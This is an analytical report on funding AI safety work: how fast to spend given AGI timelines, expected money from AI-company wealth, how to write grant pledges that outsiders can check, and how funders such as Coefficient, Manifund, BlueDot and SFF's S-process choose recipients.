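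The gains are relative and look smaller in absolute terms. In one set of results $U$ is 0.317, so a 15 per cent gain would be worth about 4 percentage points. Halving the starting money lowers $U$ to 0.219, and this loss is bigger than the one the 4 per cent rule causes in any of the nine cases.

The high rates also require confidence about when AGI will arrive. When Cook and Corlouer drew nearly all the inputs at random, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* presents a rival model, which gives about 3 per cent a year as the median date approaches. In that model, money left over after AGI still has value because donors can spend it on other good causes. Cook and Corlouer assign leftover money no value, which raises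 their rates.

An economist who skimmed the work thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He also noted that a donor who controls only part of the money must consider how other donors will react. The table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any exact percentage.

### What has changed since 2022

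When Cook and Corlouer published in 2022, a median date of 2030 was eight years away. At the end of 2026, eight years away is about 2034, so the first column of the table now fits people with that median, who would have called their expectations moderate in 2022. Soon after publication, Cook listed shorter public forecasts as an update the model needed.

Another was a fall in funding. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, part of an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors linked to effective altruism. More than half of that total, $17 billion, was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after publication.

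The remaining money then grew faster than its owners gave it away. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had about $21 billion left, including some $10 billion already in their foundation. That is a payout of 3 per cent, which matches the upper end of Cook and Corlouer's estimate of what AI safety funders were spending in 2022.

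Coefficient committed money to AI faster in 2026, but the rate depends on how much of the $21 billion is for AI safety. If the share is 15 per cent, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, Coefficient's AI commitments rose from 11 per cent of the available capital in 2025 to about 32 per cent in 2026, which is already near the top of Cook and Corlouer's range. If the share is 40 per cent, they rose from 4 per cent to 12 per cent. The true rates are lower because some of the money comes from other donors.

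### Weak projects and absorptive capacity

Spending 30 per cent of a fund each year may mean accepting projects that the funder would otherwise reject. One commenter on the model thought that lowering standards that far would clearly be a terrible idea, and concluded that the equations must be wrong somewhere. The error is probably the assumption that more spending always helps, if only slightly. But funders can run out of projects worth supporting, and a reputation for waste could make the whole field less effective.

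The break-even calculation above supports part of this objection. Suppose a weak project does 40 per cent as much good per dollar as a strong one, and the donor expects to find a strong one next year. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives first, waiting does 1.085 × 0.9, or 98 per cent, as much good as a strong grant today. A five-year wait does 89 per cent as much. Short timelines are therefore a reason to fund good projects immediately, but they justify funding weak ones only if the donor expects good ones to remain scarce or be fully funded.

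How soon a funder meets this problem depends on absorptive capacity, which is how much more money a field or organisation can use before its value per dollar falls sharply. Absorptive capacity in AI safety has grown. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) describes the change from the perspective of someone who has helped SFF choose grants three times. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024, and in 2025 many were outgrowing what the fund could give.

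Funders can also build capacity. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious organisations for problems nobody has taken on. This spending may look unproductive for a year or two, while founders hire staff and find offices, but it determines how much good work a funder can support later. Building capacity is also hard to speed up, so a funder that expects to give $50 million in 2029 should be looking for founders in 2027.

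### The expected rise in AI wealth

Donors now also have to allow for the money that others may soon give. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made a widely cited estimate from three sources of wealth:

| Source | Calculation in May 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850B | About $220B |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their 13% of a company worth $900B | About $90B |
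| Anthropic's employees | Shares for charity, including the company's match | About $60B |

The total is $370 billion, and giving away a tenth each year would come to $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors gave 15 per cent a year, they would give around $100 billion.

At November's offer price, the Anthropic pledges and match are worth about $178 billion instead of $150 billion. This raises the total to nearly $400 billion, or nearly $40 billion a year if a tenth is paid out annually. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would add $7 billion a year at the same rate.

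These sums are for all causes, not only AI safety, although the figure of $40 billion a year appears in an article titled *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Even a small share would transform the field. Five per cent of $37 billion is $1.85 billion, as much as the 13 main funders expect to give in 2026.

The weakest part of the estimate is the payout rate. Ransohoff chose 10 per cent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent a year on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. But the law requires foundations to pay out only 5 per cent and donor-advised funds nothing, and the funds' providers typically earn fees on the money that stays in them, as Fortune (2026) points out. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, expects a lot of new money but would not rely on the numbers, given the Giving Pledge's record. At 10 per cent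 a year, the OpenAI Foundation alone would give $22 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026.

Little of the money in Anthropic shares is available at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule sales in advance, many of them by at least 60 days. According to KSL, most of their shares can't be freely sold or given away until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the releases for all restricted shareholders: up to 1.6 billion shares by early February, up to 1.7 billion just after the annual results, and up to 3 billion more by mid-May at the latest. A charity could therefore receive large gifts in the second half of 2027,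 but it would be rash to hire now in anticipation of them.

The money could also shrink before it arrives. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One thought the chance was probably above 10 per cent. Such a fall would reduce Ransohoff's $37 billion to about $7 billion, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are heavily invested in AI too. A crash might come with slower AI progress, which would leave more time to prepare, but safety organisations would still have to pay salaries.

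### How fast grantmakers can grow

The pace of spending also depends on having enough people to select the grants. In 2025 GiveWell directed $418 million and Coefficient more than $1 billion, about $1.4 billion together, with some overlap because Coefficient gives partly through GiveWell. An adviser to wealthy donors offers the rule of thumb that a large grantmaker can at most double its giving each year. By that rule, the two organisations could give at most $2.8 billion in 2026 and $5.7 billion in 2027, and would not reach Ransohoff's $37 billion until 2030.

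Their record in 2026 suggests that the limit is not so strict. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's choices for 2026, more than twice what GiveWell directed from all its donors in 2025. Coefficient's AI commitments have nearly tripled. But a commitment takes less work than a disbursement, and part of the growth came from very large grants. The $160 million for Resolution is about a sixth of Coefficient's AI total for the year, and reviewing it surely took less time than reviewing 160 grants of $1 million.

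So the rule of thumb is probably a better guide to how many projects a grantmaker can examine than to how much money it can give. A grantmaker short of staff will tend to favour big, established organisations, and small or new ones may wait longest. Additional large grantmakers would help, but they would have to hire experienced staff from the same small pool.

### Giving before the large donors arrive

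A small donor can respond by giving early, as Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Giving half each year leaves the charity with $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving everything now leaves it with $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 would add 9 per cent to this year's budget but only 1 per cent to next year's. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, it produces about four and a half times as much if given now as it would next year.

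Early money may also help an organisation use later money well. Kaufman knew from running his own project that programmes take time to expand. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81 per cent, as he explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. Reid says Good Ventures, a far larger donor, is also speeding up its giving, because it expects more philanthropic money in the coming years and wants to create projects that future donors can expand.

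Kaufman named three things that could prove him wrong: Anthropic might fail, its listing might take years, or its employees might want to fund other work. The listing came about seven months earlier than a prediction market had suggested, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion instead of the rumoured $300 billion. A crash is still possible, but the employees' preferences are now the bigger uncertainty. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and MIRI, a research institute critical of the AI companies, are unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares. Donors to such groups can't assume that next year's budget will be ten times this year's, so they have less reason to give everything now.

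The argument also weakens if large funders see the same gap and fill it. If their early giving makes next year's budget only twice this year's, the advantage of giving now falls from four and a half times to one and a half times. A charity with nobody to hire this year gains little from early money except larger reserves.

Donors who followed Kaufman's advice in December 2025 gave before a steep rise in funding, though established donors such as Coefficient did more to cause that rise than the new donors he had in mind.

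### Setting a payout rate

A funder can turn this into a plan by writing down when it expects AGI. Suppose it has $100 million at the start of 2027, and puts a 30 per cent chance on AGI arriving by the end of 2029, 30 per cent on 2030 to 2035, and 40 per cent on later or never. These estimates imply a risk of AGI arriving of about 11 per cent a year until the end of 2029, and about 9 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035 if AGI has not arrived by 2030. Both are above the break-even point of 7.8 per cent, so the funder should not hold back money that good projects could use now.

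The next step is to estimate absorptive capacity. The funder can ask the organisations it trusts what they would do with 50% more funding and with double, whom they would hire, and by when. It should discount answers that depend on hiring people whom several other groups also want, and subtract what other funders are likely to give. It also has to check how many proposals its own staff can review. Suppose this leaves $18 million of strong grants in 2027, with room for $25 million in 2028 and $30 million in 2029 as new organisations start operating.

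| Year | Fund at the start | Grants | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $100M | $18M | 18% |
| 2028 | $89M | $25M | 28% |
| 2029 | $69M | $30M | 43% |

If the unspent money earns 8.5 per cent a year, the funder begins 2030 with about $43 million in case AGI comes later. The spending rate averages close to the 30 per cent in Cook and Corlouer's table for medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but it starts lower to give the field time to grow.

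The funder should also decide in advance which events would change the plan, since it is easy to explain away bad news afterwards. These thresholds are only examples:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The median date for AGI moves by two years or more | Recalculate the yearly risk and the payout |
| Large new donors start paying the same grantees | Move money to good work that those donors won't fund |
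| The fund loses half its value | Honour existing grants and cut new ones |
| Grantees still hold a third of their money unspent after a year | Stop raising the payout until they catch up |
| Strong evidence shows that AGI is months away | Release a reserve set aside for emergencies |

The reserve should probably be small. In Cook and Corlouer's model, $U$ rises by 36 per cent if the funder can spend a tenth of the money in the last six months before AGI and recognises when that period has begun. But the economist who criticised the model found an error in how it treats this period, and Cook and Corlouer expected late money to buy very little research. Keeping about 10 per cent in cash would let a funder pay for urgent testing or policy work within weeks without delaying many good grants.

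## Writing a commitment that outsiders can check

Publishing a payout plan makes it more useful to recipients, because they can start hiring before the money arrives. But they can rely on the plan only if somebody would notice the funder breaking it. Tallinn's ether-linked pledge met this condition. Many other commitments don't, because their announcements leave out one or more of seven terms.

| What to state | What the funder can do if it is missing |
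|---|---|
| Amount or percentage, and whether it counts money announced, approved or paid | Reach the target by signing agreements, then pay years later |
| Denominator of any percentage, and the date for measuring it | Shrink the total until the percentage is easy to reach |
| Period, with a first day, a last day and a yearly minimum | Put off paying without ever being late |
| Eligible recipients | Count its own projects or loosely related work |
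| Conditions | Blame a condition that nobody else knew about |
| Legal force | Let recipients mistake an intention for a debt |
| Who reports on progress, when and where | Stay silent, or delete the announcement |

A funder that promises "up to" $100 million can give nothing and keep its word, whereas "at least" commits it to a minimum. Outsiders can check a percentage only if they know the total, which OpenAI did not give when it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date". Anthropic's prospectus makes the legal force of its founders' pledges clear by calling them revocable. A signed grant agreement is stronger and may give the recipient a claim in court, although FTX's grantees learned that even money they had already received can be at risk.

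OpenAI was much more precise in February 2026 about its $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* names Renaissance Philanthropy as the administrator and gives the usual grant size as £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI also said that its money would not influence how the UK AI Security Institute selects projects. To finish checking the commitment, an outsider needs only a payment date and a receipt from the administrator.

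### The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion year

The OpenAI Foundation's larger promises are harder to track. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, its name for reducing the risks of AI. Two months later it had not said how quickly it would grant the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

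In March 2026, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, gave a nearer-term target. He wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that over the next year it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported the period as the calendar year, which would end almost three months sooner than a year from Taylor's note.

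By 29 September, progress towards the target depended on what one counted. Manifund relays these figures from the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*:

| Stage | Amount, all programmes | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, in seven commitments | $815M | 82% |
| Approved, in grant agreements | More than $750M | At least 75% |
| Paid | Nearly $200M | Just under 20% |

The Foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal. On that measure, it was well ahead of schedule if the year began in March and about on schedule if it began in January. Measured by cash paid, it was far behind in both cases. Foundations often pay large grants in instalments, so the gap between approval and payment is no sign of bad faith. If all $750 million were for three-year projects with equal yearly payments, the first year's instalments would total $250 million, and recipients could not yet use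 the other $500 million to pay salaries.

Some of the money also counts towards two promises. Taylor wrote that the $1 billion includes early investments towards the $25 billion, but did not specify how much. Even if all of it counted, meeting the larger commitment would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

The Foundation also did not divide the $1 billion among its four areas, so it could reach the total while spending very little on AI resilience. The Gates Foundation was more specific about its own $1 billion commitment, which is for access to AI and has little to do with safety. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives a period of two years and rough shares of 40 per cent each for education and health care, and 10 per cent each for agriculture and digital foundations such as language datasets. Anyone can therefore ask in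 2028 whether education received about $400 million.

Outsiders sometimes need to know more than which area a commitment will fund. In May the OpenAI Foundation set aside $250 million for work on the effects of AI on workers and economies. The money can pay for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own projects, according to a Reuters report relayed in Russian by The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*. An independent research group would want to know how much the Foundation plans to spend on its own projects.

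For AI safety, the main problem is that the Foundation said in June it would soon share its AI resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, but had still not listed them by 1 November. The programme covers child safety and natural disease outbreaks as well as the safety of AI models, so without the list outsiders cannot tell how much of the money, if any, is for AI safety.

The Foundation has shown with its community grants that it can report properly. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records that it promised $50 million to community groups in 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 of them that December and gave the rest later. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 recipients of a second $50 million. There may be good reasons for the slower disclosure on AI resilience, such as unsigned agreements or security concerns about biological research,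 and the team is still small. But the Foundation could publish the total paid and the number of grants without naming anyone.

Outsiders can eventually check spending against tax returns. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) cited the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 return, which showed that it disbursed about $7.6 million that year, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on superalignment. But Sam Altman signed that return, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), on 17 November 2025, nearly 11 months after the year ended. If the 2026 return takes as long, grantees and rival funders will have to plan without it for most of 2027.

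### Three older promises

The Navigation Fund promised $20 million a year, equal to 18 per cent of the funding that the online survey counted for the whole field in 2024, but the promise has since disappeared. The fund appears not to have paid, though this is hard to prove because it could have funded work that it regards as AI safety and Manifund does not. If the fund had published a definition of eligible work and a yearly grant list, outsiders could have checked whether it paid. A dated copy in a public archive would have preserved the original terms.

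The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a better record with a smaller sum. In October 2023 it set up its AI Safety Fund as a "$10 million+" initiative, with money from those companies and four philanthropic partners, including Tallinn. After its initial grants, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 further projects, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund thinks most of the fund was given out in 2024 and 2025, and it found no new grantees in 2026.

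The Forum seems to have delivered most of what it announced, though slowly. BlueDot Impact gave away about $9 million in the first ten months of 2026, nearly as much as the Forum's fund promised in total. The Forum's announcement of the 11 projects gives no running total or remaining balance, so outsiders cannot calculate how much is left. They also cannot see what each company contributed. OpenAI's part is visible only because its nonprofit's tax return lists a $1 million grant in 2024 to the fund at the Meridian Institute, the original administrator. Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A commitment should name who takes over reporting if its administrator closes.

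Most of the money pledged at OpenAI's founding never arrived. In December 2015 OpenAI announced that backers including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel had committed $1 billion, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It later said its nonprofit had received about $130.5 million in donations, or 13 per cent of the pledge.

In March 2024, while Musk was suing the company, OpenAI published emails showing how the $1 billion figure was chosen. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. According to OpenAI, he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. OpenAI had an interest in making his share look small, but by every account the total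 was far below $1 billion. The 2015 announcement did not list each backer's amount or any payment dates, so the public could not tell who had fallen short. The donors' reasons for giving also changed in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and could raise money from investors.

### Computing time and other gifts in kind

When a donor pledges goods or services instead of cash, the donor usually decides what they are worth. NVIDIA, for example, has committed computing "valued at $250 million" to British research over five years. If that figure is the price a customer would pay today, it probably overstates what the gift will cost NVIDIA.

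One reason is that the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall as faster chips arrive. Suppose NVIDIA supplies the same computing each year, worth $50 million at 2026 prices, and the price drops by 25 per cent a year. A customer who paid the going rate each year would spend

$$50 \times (1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4) \approx \$153\text{ million}$$

The other reason is that the price includes the seller's profit. If profit is half the price, the seller's cost falls to about $76 million, and computing that would otherwise sit idle costs the seller little more than the electricity. These rates are invented, and a shortage of chips would weaken this second reason, because NVIDIA would lose a whole sale if it turned away a paying customer to supply a researcher.

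Donated computing may be worth less to the recipient than its price. A research group that would spend $1 million of a $5 million cash grant on computing gets much less from $5 million of computing than from the cash, because it still has to find money for salaries elsewhere. Researchers who train large models might value the computing at nearly its full price.

A checkable pledge of computing would state a physical quantity, such as hours per year on a named chip, and who decides which projects get those hours. It could also give a dollar value, with the price and date used to calculate it. Gifts that combine cash with other support should list the cash separately. Mercor, a company that supplies expert workers to AI developers, announced $5 million for safety research in September 2026. The sum can cover researchers' hours and conference stipends, but also the time of experts from Mercor's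 own platform. Without a breakdown, an outsider cannot tell how much of the $5 million will be cash.

### Conditional and matching pledges

Tallinn's offer of $10 million to Lightcone Commons depended on other funders giving another $10 million. A condition like this can help a new organisation, since nobody wants to be the only backer of something too small to work. The other amounts listed at the launch would have met the condition. They came to about $14.3 million: roughly $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and the rest from two funds and two individuals. Without Moskovitz, the total would have been about $9.3 million, so his contribution could have decided whether Tallinn's $10 million arrived.

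A matching pledge avoids such a sudden change in the amount paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* defines its Matching Pledges, introduced in 2025, as commitments to match outside donations to a recipient at some rate, up to a fixed amount. At 2 to 1 with a limit of $300,000, a group that raises $60,000 gets another $120,000. Donations beyond the first $150,000 are not matched.

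A pledge to match other donations should include an example of how the matching rate works, because people can read a ratio either way. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus another $5 million "at a 1:2 matching rate", for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security. The prize can reach $20 million if he gives $1 for every $2 from others, but only $12.5 million if he gives $2 for every $1. SFF's stated range of $5 million to $20 million fits the first reading.

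If a donor gives $50,000 to a research group and a funder matches it 2 to 1, the funder contributes $100,000. Whether the match adds money depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with that $100,000.

| Without the donation, the funder would have | What the donor's gift adds, in dollars for this group |
|---|---|
| Kept the $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Given it to a group 80 per cent as good | $70,000 |
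| Given it to the same group anyway | $50,000 |

In the middle row, the match moves $100,000 from work worth $80,000 to work worth $100,000, a gain of $20,000 on top of the donor's own money. Cases like this are probably common in AI safety, because a funder such as Tallinn gives tens of millions of dollars a year to the field and would probably spend an unclaimed match elsewhere in it. Donors should be sceptical of a claim that a match triples their impact.

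The outside money may not be new, either. About $2 million of the Lightcone Commons total came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing and had to give the money to someone. But if a match persuades people to donate $150,000 instead of $100,000, it has raised an extra $50,000, even if the funder's own share was always going to be spent on AI safety. A funder should publish the match's rate, limit and deadline, whether donations already promised will count, and where unclaimed money will go, so that outsiders can judge how much new money the match raises.

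Whoever publishes a conditional commitment should also report whether the condition was met. By 1 November Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, far above the $24.3 million implied by its launch list, counting Tallinn. But its website no longer gave an amount for Tallinn or Moskovitz, so readers could not confirm that the original $10 million had arrived or find out who had supplied the rest.

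### A vague pledge rewritten

Consider an invented foundation that announces: "We are committing up to $100 million to ensure that AI is safe for everyone." It could keep that promise by giving nothing, by funding spam filters or by waiting until 2060. A version that outsiders can check takes longer to read:

> From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031, the Foundation will pay at least $60 million in cash for AI safety, including at least $8 million in each calendar year. A payment counts when the recipient gets it. Recipients must be independent of the Foundation and its donors, and must use the money for research or policy work on preventing people from losing control of AI systems or using them to cause mass deaths. If the Foundation's investments are worth less than $160 million on 31 December, the next year's minimum will fall to 5 per cent of their value, and the $60 million total will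 fall by the same amount. There are no other conditions. This is a public statement of intent and creates no legal claim, but signed grant agreements are binding. By 31 March each year, the Foundation will publish every grant, with the amounts approved and paid, and an outside accountant will confirm the totals. The Foundation will keep earlier versions of this pledge online.

The second kind of announcement has a smaller headline number, which may be why funders prefer the first. But it lets research groups plan much better, because they know that at least $8 million a year will reach the field unless the foundation loses a lot of money, and they can check the previous December's valuation to see whether it has.

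The rewritten pledge still leaves the foundation plenty of freedom. The yearly minimums add up to $40 million, so it can move the other $20 million between years. It also has not promised anything to a particular organisation. It needs this freedom because a good project in 2027 may look poor by 2029, and a new danger may require work that nobody has thought of yet.

Strict terms can also make funders promise less. That is a drawback if they would have kept the larger promise, but a funder that commits to a minimum can still exceed it. For most of its rounds, SFF has published a forecast and later the result beside it. In eight of 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024, the result was above the forecast or the top of its range, and in the other three it was within the range. One of the eight exceeded the forecast only with grants that another programme had organised. Applicants could learn from that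 record to treat SFF's estimates as cautious, which is more than they could learn from a single ambitious target.

A funder can keep some grants private and change its strategy without hiding how much it has paid. Some grants need privacy, for example to protect a whistleblower or a researcher working under a hostile government. The funder can show those grants to an outside accountant and publish only their total. If it changes its strategy, it can publish the new terms with a date and explain why it dropped the old ones.

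## Choosing who selects the grants

A funder who has published a checkable pledge still has to decide who picks the recipients. Judging research on AI systems takes time and specialist knowledge that few wealthy people have, so most delegate the choice.

### Routes for delegating

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna built up a full-time staff at Coefficient Giving, which now has 217 employees. Manifund estimates that about 75 of them work on AI safety, counting a share of the support staff. The staff find most grantees through their own research, not through applications. Coefficient's two main public lists show 232 grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million. That is about five for each of the 43 people now on its AI teams, which leaves time to examine an organisation closely. However, people the staff don't know have few ways to be considered. Coefficient does run some open calls, for example for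 training programmes, and promises decisions within three months.

Staff take up a small share of the budget only at a large funder. If each of the 75 people costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is about $19 million, or less than 2 per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give. A donor with $1 million a year would spend a quarter of it on one such employee.

Smaller donors can share specialists. Longview Philanthropy has ten people in its AI programme, who recommend grants to donors and run pooled funds. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. The Astralis Foundation runs a pooled fund and says no single donor dominates it. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which protects its independence but means Anthropic staff cannot contribute.

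Astralis Foundation doesn't normally take unsolicited applications, but it sometimes runs an open call. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Astralis asked for an initial application that would take under an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

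Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, individuals who make grants on their own judgement. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and the money can arrive within days. About two staff members handled $7.05 million for some 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, because regrantors and other donors assessed the projects. A regrantor may know a promising researcher years before a large foundation does. But the donor relies heavily on one person's taste and friendships, and an applicant with a sensitive project may not want to describe it in public.

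BlueDot Impact specialises in small, fast grants. An application for its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into the field take 12 days on average, and seed grants for new projects take about four weeks. By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200. At one working day each, they would have taken a Coefficient specialist more than five years. Coefficient evidently sees the advantage of leaving such grants to BlueDot, since in September it closed its own career grants programme and paid BlueDot to take it over.

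A funder can also let a public body select the grants, as the backers of the Alignment Project did. The UK AI Security Institute chooses the projects, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for independent alignment research without choosing who does it. The Alignment Project's £27 million comes to about £450,000 for each of its first 60 or so projects. The arrangement suits a donor who wants to fund alignment research and trusts a government institute with technical staff, but not one who wants to fund a campaign against the government's AI policy.

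| Route | Time to a decision | Who does the work | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff (Coefficient) | Up to 3 months for open calls | About 75 specialists and support staff | A grants list with large gaps |
| Advisers and pooled funds (Longview, Astralis) | Up to 8 weeks for Astralis's open call | 10 people in Longview's AI programme and 12 staff at Astralis | Some grantees and totals |
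| Regrantors (Manifund) | Often days | About 2 staff, plus the regrantors | Nearly everything |
| Fast small grants (BlueDot) | 5 days to about 4 weeks | About 20 staff, who also run courses | Running totals for most programmes |
| Joint public fund (Alignment Project) | Depends on the call | A government research institute | The total, but not each backer's share |

A programme's decision time can be a poor guide to how fast it gives money away. The Falcon Fund, run by a Manifund regrantor, aims to decide within a week. Five months after its launch, it had given away $140,000 of its $500,000, presumably because good proposals took longer to find than to judge. Open calls can run late. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety research in May and promised decisions in the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November.

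Open calls also take up applicants' time. Grantmaking.ai, a programme under Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million in 2026 and funded 33. If each application took five hours, the 548 unsuccessful ones took 2,740 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Short forms reduce this waste, and Coefficient avoids much of it by approaching organisations itself. But a grantmaker that approaches only people it knows won't find out what others would have proposed.

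### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) assembles a new group of part-time recommenders for each round and uses software to combine their judgements. This method is called the S-process, with "S" for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

The application form automatically requests a speculation grant. These are quick grants from about 40 people, called Speculators, who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. A speculation grant also guarantees the application a place in the next full round, which takes six to eight months. Recommenders can add an application without one, but they rarely do.

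The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Requests that Speculators turn down seldom reach the evaluation, so the percentage doesn't measure an applicant's chance of getting a speculation grant, though applicants could easily misread it that way.

When recommenders in the full round recommend money for the same organisation, SFF deducts what the Speculators have already given. If the Speculators gave more than the recommended amount, the organisation keeps the difference. In 2025, Speculators had awarded the Secure AI Project $520,000 before the recommenders recommended $383,000.

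Recommenders then estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. SFF calls this estimate a marginal utility function, and it usually falls as an organisation gets more money, because the most valuable work comes first. The simplest version is a straight line:

$$v(x) = v_0\left(1-\frac{x}{m}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the money the applicant has already received in the round, $v_0$ is the value of the first dollar, and $m$ is the amount at which another dollar would be worthless. Recommenders discuss the applications in meetings and adjust their curves as they learn more.

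A straight line favours applicants who can make a plausible case for a large budget. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 at each of two equally good groups, but one can use up to $200,000 and the other up to $1 million. Once each has $100,000, the next dollar is worth 5 at the first group and 9 at the second, so the second will attract more money. This is right if the second group really has more good work to do, but recommenders have to check that it isn't just asking for more.

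The funder draws a similar curve for each recommender to show how much he or she values letting that person direct each further dollar. A funder who trusts one recommender's judgement more can let that person direct more of the money. The software then simulates the resulting grants, and the funder can see how a different weighting would change them.

The money goes out in turns. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, explains, each participant gives to the remaining opportunity that he or she values most. In symbols, when recommender $i$ has a turn, the next small sum goes to the applicant

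$$j^* = \arg\max_j\; v_{ij}(x_j)$$

where $v_{ij}(x_j)$ is the value that recommender $i$ sees in the next dollar for applicant $j$, who already has $x_j$. Money from one recommender moves the applicant along everyone's curves, so the others will usually see less need to add to it. At the end the funder can adjust the amounts, and has the final say.

### An example with two recommenders

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. A research lab, a training course and a think tank have applied. Ana thinks the lab is outstanding, while Ben sees no value in it. For simplicity, the funder allocates the money in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third step.

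| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 20, 18, 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Course | 12, 10, 8 | 17, 15, 13 | 14.5, 12.5, 10.5 |
| Think tank | 12, 10, 8 | 18, 16, 14 | 15, 13, 11 |

With equal trust, the two take three turns each.

| Turn | Recommender | Recipient of $50,000 | Value to that recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lab | 20 |
| 2 | Ben | Think tank | 18 |
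| 3 | Ana | Lab | 18 |
| 4 | Ben | Course | 17 |
| 5 | Ana | Lab | 16 |
| 6 | Ben | Think tank | 16 |

The lab gets $150,000, the think tank $100,000 and the course $50,000. If the funder averaged the two sets of scores instead, the course and the think tank would have the six highest values between them. They would get $150,000 each, and the lab would get nothing.

One strong supporter is therefore enough to get an applicant a grant in the S-process. The funder's weighting affects only the amount. If the funder trusted Ben with twice as much money, Ana would have two turns and Ben four, and each applicant would get $100,000.

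Averaging looks better if both recommenders use the same scale and are equally likely to be right. If Ana's values are correct, the grants chosen by taking turns are worth 88 in total and those chosen by averaging are worth 60. If Ben's are correct, taking turns yields 51 and averaging yields 93. The expected value is 69.5 for taking turns and 76.5 for averaging, so the S-process, which takes turns, gives up about 9 per cent.

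But those assumptions seldom hold. Ben's zero may mean only that he ran out of time. SFF requires recommenders to skim every application that has a speculation grant but not to evaluate each one fully. If a blank counts as zero, averaging penalises an application for every recommender who did not study it. Taking turns lets recommenders concentrate on what they know best.

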